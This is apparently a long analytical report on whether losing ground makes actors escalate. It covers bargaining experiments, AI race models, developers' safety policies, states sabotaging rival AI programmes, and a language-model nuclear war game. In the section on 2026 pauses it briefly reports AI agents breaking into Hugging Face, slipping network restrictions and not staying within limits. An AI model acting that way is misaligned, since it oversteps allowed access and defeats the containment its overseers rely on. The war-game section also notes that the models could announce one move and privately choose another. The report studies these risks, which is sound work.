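Among the Nanjing students who kept the same partner, a declining player was also about 37 percentage points more likely to attack if the pair had fought in the previous round. Hostility may have built up, or some declining players may have preferred to fight in most rounds. Abbink and colleagues adjusted for the latest offer and the number of rounds played, but not for lasting differences between pairs. The same problem affects the finding that states with more past disputes are more likely to have another. Researchers could solve it in a laboratory by having the computer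 start some fights at random and then comparing how those pairs and the others behaved later.

### Why declining powers fight less than students

The experiments differ most clearly from history in how often the declining side attacks. Students in that position attacked in more than half the rounds of the basic Nanjing game. Most of the declining great powers MacDonald and Parent studied retrenched, and at most 22% were involved in a war around the time they lost their rank. But those states had already been overtaken, so a closer comparison is with the 11% of declining players who fought after the balance shifted.

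The Nanjing game gives some support to the idea that an actor is more dangerous while it expects to fall behind than afterwards. The support is limited because only players who had already chosen peace once reached the second stage.

In the basic game, as in Fearon's model, the declining side could only accept or fight. Real states can at least talk, and when the students could chat, attacks fell by about half. The version with chat is therefore a better comparison for most real rivalries.

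The stakes were also low, with the whole prize in a Nanjing round worth about 60 US cents. Renshon argues that raising moderate stakes usually changes behaviour little, but the research he has in mind concerns payments to participants, who did not risk their lives or their country. In Nanjing, the cost of a fight relative to the prize mattered a great deal. When it rose to 9 tokens, attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds. This fits the absence of great-power wars since nuclear weapons spread, but the implication makes Abbink and colleagues uneasy, because the easiest way to increase the losses from war is to build more destructive weapons.

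Most of these experiments also study individuals, although governments and firms decide in groups. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, ran three experiments on first strikes between groups. In the first, people who faced a possible attack felt intense fear but were no more likely to strike first. In the other two, Song gave the groups features of real ones, such as leaders or punishments, and people did tend to strike first. If that result holds up, how a group is organized may affect whether its members' fear leads to an attack.

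In the one-sided button game, hardly anyone attacked a harmless opponent, yet by Lebow's lower count, about half the wars that rising and dominant powers started were against weak states. The obvious reason is that weak states have land and resources, while the harmless player had nothing the attacker could take. The game therefore does not show that a state becomes safe by disarming.

Long-standing hostility is the hardest to reproduce in an experiment. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had American, Chinese and Japanese students play the button game against each other, so that they brought their countries' history with them. But researchers can't assign nationality at random, and Chinese and Japanese students differ in other ways besides what they learned at school about the 1930s.

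## How AI developers behave when rivals gain ground

Formal models of races between AI developers predict when a developer will cut safety testing short to release a system sooner. Researchers can partly compare these predictions with what developers have done by using company policies, announcements and press reports, but outsiders rarely see the reasons for a particular safety decision.

### Trading safety for speed

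*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

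A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, $1 - e$ if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that doesn't resent its rival could still have a high $e$ because it would go bankrupt if the rival won, or because it thinks the rival would misuse the technology.

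Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5.

1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by choosing a level just under 0.4, which is worth about 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team cuts its precautions and overtakes.
2. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team has to go below 0.2 to win. That is worth slightly less than 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team stays behind.
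3. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, the safest level at which it keeps first place. It wins, and causes a disaster 60% of the time.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then:

| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

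The second team never wins here, so it never causes the disaster itself, but it makes the race dangerous by being close enough to threaten the leader. A leader that is losing ground therefore takes more risks, as the decline claim predicts, but the race gets safer if the second team falls further behind.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The race is safer when capability varies a lot between teams, because a team then gains little by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge increases the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither knows even its own capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if both know everything. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so ignorance is still safest, but sharing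 information is safer than keeping it private.

Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that an actor that overestimates its rival may raise the risk by putting too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

### When the trailing side is the dangerous one

In the model above, a team that is behind can win only if the leader lets it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study races between states and find that the laggard itself can be the danger. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If the sides are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

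A developer that is behind may be more willing to deploy a risky technology when doing so gives it a better chance of winning. As a simplified example, suppose it will certainly lose unless it deploys now, which gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing without a disaster. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and losing to a rival as a loss of $e$, its expected loss is $e$ if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6$e$ if it deploys, so it deploys if $e$ is above 0.25. With only a 2% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only if $e$ were above about 0.83. However, a developer that catches up may be able to wait, or to deploy something it understands better.

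Safety research can backfire in the same example. A laggard with an $e$ of 0.2 would not deploy if the chance of disaster were 10%. If researchers cut that chance to 5%, it would deploy, raising the risk it posed from zero to 5%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies.

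In both models, a competitor with no real chance of winning is fairly harmless. The models differ on closer races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower gap always makes the leader less careful, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, two hostile competitors can be safer when they are level. Testing either model would require knowing how far behind a developer thought it was and how much losing would have hurt it.

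### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

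Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The last condition limits how far safeguards can fall. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival's rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. If every developer had the same clause, one careless developer could bring all the others down almost to its own level, but no lower. Each might honestly judge that its own reduction added little to the overall risk, even if the reductions together added a lot.

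The clause is weak evidence for the decline claim because OpenAI can use it while far ahead, and cannot use it against a rival that overtakes it with strong safeguards. Ordinary profit-seeking explains the clause well enough, since safeguards cost money and can put off customers whether or not a company is in the lead. The clause also only reserves the right to lower safeguards, so it does not show that OpenAI has lowered them.

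In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy more directly. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

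Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. The change also involves expected decline, because Anthropic argues that it would lose its position by pausing. However, Anthropic does not present the change in the policy as a response to being overtaken. Even a company that expected to keep its lead would have commercial reasons not to promise a pause that could drive away customers and investors.

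Another reason for the change has little to do with rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could require very costly measures or even a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who takes significant responsibility for the change says the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that the old policy had clearly read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

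Anthropic made some of its commitments conditional on what its rivals do, but it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons regardless. It also promises to follow its stricter recommendations in some situations where it is confident that other developers are following them too. Such conditional promises can make everyone safer, but only if each developer can check what the others are doing. The policy still included an appendix on competitors when version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

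### Emergencies after a rival's release

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to review AI products faster and reconsider how much risk it would accept in releasing them.

Google's plan to accept more risk is probably the best public example of a developer doing so because a rival had gained ground. Google was behind in public chatbots, though not obviously in research, and feared for its search business. But any company would want to protect a product that earned most of its revenue. The plan also does not show which tests Google later shortened, or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

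OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3. According to press reports, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. The company was losing its lead, but the reports were about postponed products, not weaker safeguards. Performance-feedback theory predicts this kind of search for improvements. Returning to the familiar core product also looks a little like threat-rigidity.

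In both cases managers wanted their staff to work faster. To count either as escalation, a researcher would need evidence that the company dropped a test, overruled a safety team or released a model it would otherwise have held back.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers have also paused or slowed their work while their rivals were close. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. In August, OpenAI slowed its training more broadly, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and it had found early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

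OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other Astra workloads stayed paused until they met new security requirements. OpenAI says these measures were very costly and delayed its research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

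Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards, so the slowdown partly tested an earlier promise. OpenAI continued some of the work, but it did not cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to continue.

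A self-interested company might have done the same, because another break-in could have exposed OpenAI's own systems, driven away customers or led to lawsuits. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack alone at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had underscored their urgency.

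The slowdown was also short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and began releasing Astra on September 3. Other companies had little time to pull ahead, and one of them, Anthropic, said on August 31 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI's actions in late September are harder to reconcile with the decline claim. Early that month, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were level on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and it led the index by the end of the month. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions on September 20, and OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported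 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

OpenAI held back a model just after a rival had overtaken it on at least one measure. That counts against any claim that losing ground reliably makes developers reckless. But OpenAI's executives may not have thought they were behind, because they also knew what their unreleased models could do. Releasing a model that ignored its limits could also have hurt the company's business, especially while regulators and the press were watching it closely.

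Public records may also misrepresent how careful developers are. A company has much more reason to announce that it paused for safety than that it shortened a test. Leaks probably correct some of this bias, but leaked memos about emergencies are more newsworthy than evidence that an ordinary safety review went ahead on schedule.

### Calling for everyone to slow down

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of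 Meta did not seem to think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary.

Agreement between competitors is consistent with the race models, because even a purely self-interested team would often want a joint slowdown. In the worked case, the leader's expected payoff was 0.4 and the second team's was 0.2. If both could commit to full safety, these would rise to 1 and 0.5. An executive can therefore sincerely support a joint slowdown and still race when nobody else slows down.

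Altman's promise to match Anthropic is more informative, because accepting outside evaluators requires the company to give something up. It also suggests that rivals can copy each other's precautions as well as their shortcuts. But putting evaluators in a company does not by itself slow development. Their effect depends on what they can see and whether managers have to listen to them.

Staff also pressed for a joint approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and companies to pace development together. It also quotes Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organization, who warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down alone, it risked being "replaced by Anthropic". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more hopeful, arguing that pacing requires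 only enough time for developers to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Moës's warning becomes more serious as a pause gets longer. A developer can probably recover from two weeks without training, but it could lose customers and staff over six months. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that competition does not prevent short, costly delays, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would accept lasting second place if safety required it.

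### Losing a lead that lasts a few weeks

Leads in AI can be so short that it is unclear when a developer is in decline. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer matches the top score and then releases nothing for three months, it will typically fall about 3.5 points behind. Yet its research may be moving as fast as ever, and its next model may put it back in the lead.

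Suppose two developers each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each new model is the best so far. Both spend half the year behind, but neither is in decline. A better sign of decline than being behind would be that a developer's new models no longer reach first place, or hold it for a shorter time with each release.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems also shrank quickly, from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads are this temporary, a trailing developer has less reason to gamble, because it can expect another chance. By contrast, the declining state in Fearon's model attacks because its loss of position is permanent.

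A short lead might matter much more if AI systems did most of the research. Anthropic sets one of its risk thresholds at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Suppose a developer reaches this point three months before its rival. In those three months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in six. When the rival's research also doubles in speed, the rival is still three months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. One doubling doesn't make the lead permanent, but a developer that expected several might see even a brief delay as decisive.

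A developer's behavior depends more on whether its executives believe rivals are gaining ground than on benchmark scores, and their public statements may not reveal what they believe. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the American government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He argues that companies use such warnings to oppose regulation. OpenAI may well have believed the warning, but it would have had much the same reason to issue it if it had felt secure.

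### Hostility between the people in charge

Personal hostility is a separate explanation for risky behaviour. The usual example is Musk, who helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018, later started xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024. Some of Anthropic's founders also used to work at OpenAI, so several of the leading rivalries are between former colleagues.

A lawsuit can show that people are in conflict, and it may be expensive for both sides, but it doesn't show that either side changed a safety decision. People sue for reasons other than resentment, such as money, influence over a competitor or a belief that they are legally in the right. If xAI released a model with weak safeguards, its position in the race or its need for revenue could explain the choice without any resentment towards OpenAI.

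Musk's support for Amodei's essay is equally hard to interpret. He may have been worried about safety, wanted OpenAI to slow down, or thought that a slower race would help xAI. But his support shows that a chief executive who is hostile towards one rival can still support a slowdown that would also apply to his own company.

Internal records of safety decisions made after different rivals' releases would be better evidence. If a company shortened its tests whenever any strong competitor released a model, ordinary competition would be enough to explain it. Hostility would be more plausible if the company did so only after one competitor's releases and not after commercially similar releases by others.

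## Whether states might attack or sabotage a rival's AI programme

A government that falls behind in AI can cut corners to catch up, as a company can, but it can also try to damage the rival's programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments will do this if a rival bids for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state expects its rivals to disable any such project, so none should dare to start one. The idea is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

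Much of this is the preventive motive applied to AI, but a state might also attack because it fears that a rival will lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. A state comfortably in the lead could have the same fear, so an attack on an AI programme would not by itself show that the attacker feared decline.

The argument depends on four premises: AI could give one state a decisive advantage, rivals could foresee this, sabotage would work, and the attacker could tolerate the retaliation.

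### How much a lead in AI would be worth

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a near-perfect missile defence.

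Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack, doubts that any state could get such a monopoly. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and could not be tested realistically. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. The target could also add decoys, or hide weapons at sea or inside the attacker's territory. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States to invade or coerce it.

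He compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. A lead in AI would be much more useful in the first kind of conflict than in the second.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind has less to fear, because it could still refuse the concessions that matter most to it. It might still lose on lesser issues. Fearon accepts that early users of advanced AI might seize marginal territory, and that if only one side could disable its enemy's military networks, that ability could be very powerful for a while.

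Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also think Fearon is too ready to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, which doesn't necessarily make it improbable. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that superintelligence *would* defeat nuclear deterrence. The legal think tank LawAI argues that deterrence matters more than the race, because the winner won't rule the world if AI leaves deterrence intact, and everyone is in danger whoever wins if AI undermines it.

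A narrow lead might not be enough either, as a state might need to be many generations of models ahead. A rival that steals or imitates the best models could keep the gap small, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The main exception would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that the gap widens faster than spies can close it. Theft may also be more attractive than sabotage, because a government that copies a rival's model can use it.

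### Seeing it coming

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI developers is relatively easy, and that satellites could easily spot a giant government project. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, agrees that outsiders can make informed estimates of how much computing power a country has. But they can't easily tell who controls a data centre or what it is being used for, and better algorithms can get more out of the same chips.

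*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, is one of several analyses of this problem published by RAND, an American research organization. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. A government worried about a rival's AI may therefore never have a particular date to fear, as German leaders in 1914 feared 1917.

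False alarms would probably be common. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. If it is, intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90% of the time, and if it isn't, they raise it 10% of the time. An alarm would be correct only about 16% of the time (0.018 / 0.116), so a government that attacked at the first alarm would usually be attacking a project that was not close to a decisive breakthrough.

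Officials may also disbelieve a correct warning. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. This disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but it may lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI. A dramatic demonstration could end it quickly, leaving officials little time to check what they had seen.

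### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They cite Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as a precedent. They argue that defence is impractical because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

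Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would work. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a successful strike on a data centre would leave the rival with its researchers and most of what they had learned. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave fewer obvious targets.

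Sabotage would therefore probably delay a programme rather than end it, and the attacker would have to decide when to strike. An early attack would rest on poor evidence and give the rival time to rebuild. But Mazarr points out that a rival that had already reached superintelligence could stop the attack altogether, so an attacker that waited for better evidence might act too late.

The threat of sabotage can deter a government even if sabotage isn't certain. The government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project it had a 30% chance of losing. But it might also spend more on security, or split the project between secret sites, and its rivals would then know even less about it.

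### Living with the retaliation

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet and was working on a technology with an obvious military use. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be harder to justify and much more dangerous.

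Even so, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI is clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

Covert sabotage looks safer than an open attack. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some cyberattacks would leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble, partly because training runs often go wrong anyway. But they also say that deterrence requires each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. That is hard to combine with secrecy, because a rival that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't be discouraged from trying again. If a government announces a general policy of sabotage but hides each act, its rival may blame it for every ordinary failure.

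Mazarr mainly objects that mutual assured AI malfunction reverses the logic of the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side had a reason to strike first because the other could retaliate. Mutual assured AI malfunction depends on a standing threat to strike first on the basis of ambiguous evidence.

The state that is ahead might be the more likely attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would push states towards preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. A version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting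 one. This fits the bargaining models, since the only state with AGI would be strong now but might expect its rivals to catch up.

### Which side thinks it is losing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government publicly talks as if it were about to lose. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which makes losing sound disastrous, but also as claiming that the United States leads China and will continue to do so.

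Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. He adds that most reports on Chinese officials' views agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. These reports are second-hand evidence, and Chinese planning documents would be better. Rendall and colleagues also find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that almost all promotion of the claim that China is racing has come from people linked to the United States.

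The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed, so by that measure the United States is in relative decline. But American controls on chips could make China expect to fall behind. Each government could therefore find evidence that it was losing, or that it wasn't.

A government that expects only to trail in AI also has much less reason to attack a rival's programme than one that expects to lose almost all its power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, begins with the premise that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power.

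Beliefs about the technology also affect how aggressively people are willing to act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to AGI, participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, which also give doubters a chance to object.

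### Chip controls and Taiwan

Export controls and investment restrictions fall short of an attack because they can slow a rival's programme but don't damage anything it already has. They also don't show that a government is close to using force, since it may have chosen them as a safer alternative. American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

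Controls could still make conflict more likely by leading one side to believe that its chance to act is running out. Chinese leaders have a reason to act early if they expect controls to leave them further behind every year, but they have a reason to wait if they expect their own chip industry to catch up. The same expectations would have the opposite effect in Washington, where leaders who think Chinese chipmakers will soon catch up may feel that their own advantage is about to end.

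Controls might also create resentment, because a particular rival imposes them deliberately. But resentment is hard to tell apart from a practical wish for chips. If Chinese hostility faded soon after the United States relaxed the controls, the practical motive would be the better explanation. If China turned down useful chips to hurt American companies, resentment would be more plausible, although China might also turn them down to protect its own chipmakers.

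Japan went to war in 1941 after the United States had cut off its oil. That is the obvious warning for a state that cuts off a rival's AI chips, but the comparison is loose. Chips keep working for years, whereas a navy burns its fuel, and a country short of chips can smuggle more, rent computing power abroad or make its own.

Taiwan is the hardest case because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Suppose the United States makes 10 units of advanced chips a year and buys 100 from Taiwan, while China makes 20 and buys 10 from Taiwan under tight controls, or 60 without them.

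| Situation | New chips for the United States | New chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan producing, tight controls | 110 | 30 |
| Taiwan producing, no controls | 110 | 80 |
| Taiwan's production stops | 10 | 20 |

In an invented example, China would lose 60 units from a halt in Taiwan's chip production without export controls, but only 10 with tight controls. The United States would lose 100 either way. Tight controls therefore reduce China's reasons to keep the factories running. A war would harm both countries far more than the loss of chips alone, but a policy meant to preserve a lead could still make a crisis over Taiwan more tempting to China.

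Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a crisis more likely to become a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more chips at home, which would reduce its losses if Taiwan's production stopped but might also give it less reason to defend Taiwan. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI race, so it would be hard to tell after a war there how much AI had contributed to it.

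### Talks, inspections and stronger defences

In June 2026, Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said both sides had agreed to the name, but China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

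An incident channel could help if one side suspected sabotage after an ordinary failure, or if an AI system attacked foreign networks without orders, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. According to press reports, Trump said the day after the announcement that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The dialogue suggests that both governments now take the risks of advanced AI seriously enough to discuss them, which slightly weakens the argument based on officials' disbelief.

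Agreed limits would need verification. Brundage suggests accounting for how a country uses most of its computing power, so that inspectors only have to worry about the small remainder. He warns that comparable arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research.

Experts disagree about whether governments should also protect their AI programmes. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to disperse and harden their systems so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. Hendrycks and colleagues favour formal understandings not to fortify large data centres, because even rumours of fortification could suggest that a state was preparing to pull far ahead of its rivals.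 Hardening should help if states would attack mainly because the target looked easy, but it could make an attack more likely if they feared being unable to stop a rival later.

### How close this is to preventive war

The two governments probably can't make binding commitments not to exploit a future lead in AI, and this inability is one of the conditions for a preventive war. Promises alone won't solve the problem, and nobody has yet developed an inspection system that might.

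Other conditions for attack or sabotage do not seem to hold. Openly attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be extremely dangerous, and sabotage might only delay the rival's programme. Neither government has publicly shown that it expects an imminent, permanent defeat. Most declining great powers have retrenched, which is another reason to expect restraint.

Outsiders can't know what leaders privately expect or how close a secret programme is to a breakthrough. They may not notice covert sabotage either, since even a developer whose training run failed might not know why. The lack of a known attack is therefore good evidence that states have avoided open conflict over AI, but weak evidence that they haven't secretly sabotaged each other's programmes.

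## Experiments with language models in simulated conflicts

Historians rarely know exactly what a government expected when it attacked. By contrast, researchers who put a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) into a simulated crisis write everything the model is told about the situation, and can repeat the simulation many times. They can therefore test fairly directly whether a model escalates more when it is losing or after an opponent breaks a promise. The best-known of these experiments tests neither well, partly because its instructions may have led the models to some of the results.

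### A nuclear crisis with three models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. All three companies have since released newer models. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army. In each turn:

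1. Each model assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces a move, then privately chooses one, which can be different.
4. Both moves take effect at once. The side that escalated further gains territory, usually in proportion to the gap.

The models chose from 30 options, each with a value that Payne hid from them. Complete surrender was −95, returning to the pre-crisis positions was 0, and all-out conventional war was 100. The first use of a tactical nuclear weapon was 450, a threat to destroy cities was 850, and full nuclear war was 1,000. A model won outright if it got 5 points ahead on territory.

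Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

| Model | Average move, no deadline | Average move, deadline | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1–3 | 3–5 |

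GPT-5.2 changed the most, with the median of its highest move per game rising from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was almost 4 points ahead on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, which got a lot of press attention. But the average game involved about 31 separate decisions, and if each had only a 7% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 90% of games would include at least one.

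### The deadline and the story around it

Payne thinks deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but he acknowledges that he can't fully isolate their effect, because he built them into particular scenarios instead of adding them to some games at random. The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the opponent was apparently hours away from a nuclear first strike. In another, it was planning to overthrow the government, and Payne told the models that "all options must be considered". A model might escalate in those situations even with unlimited time.

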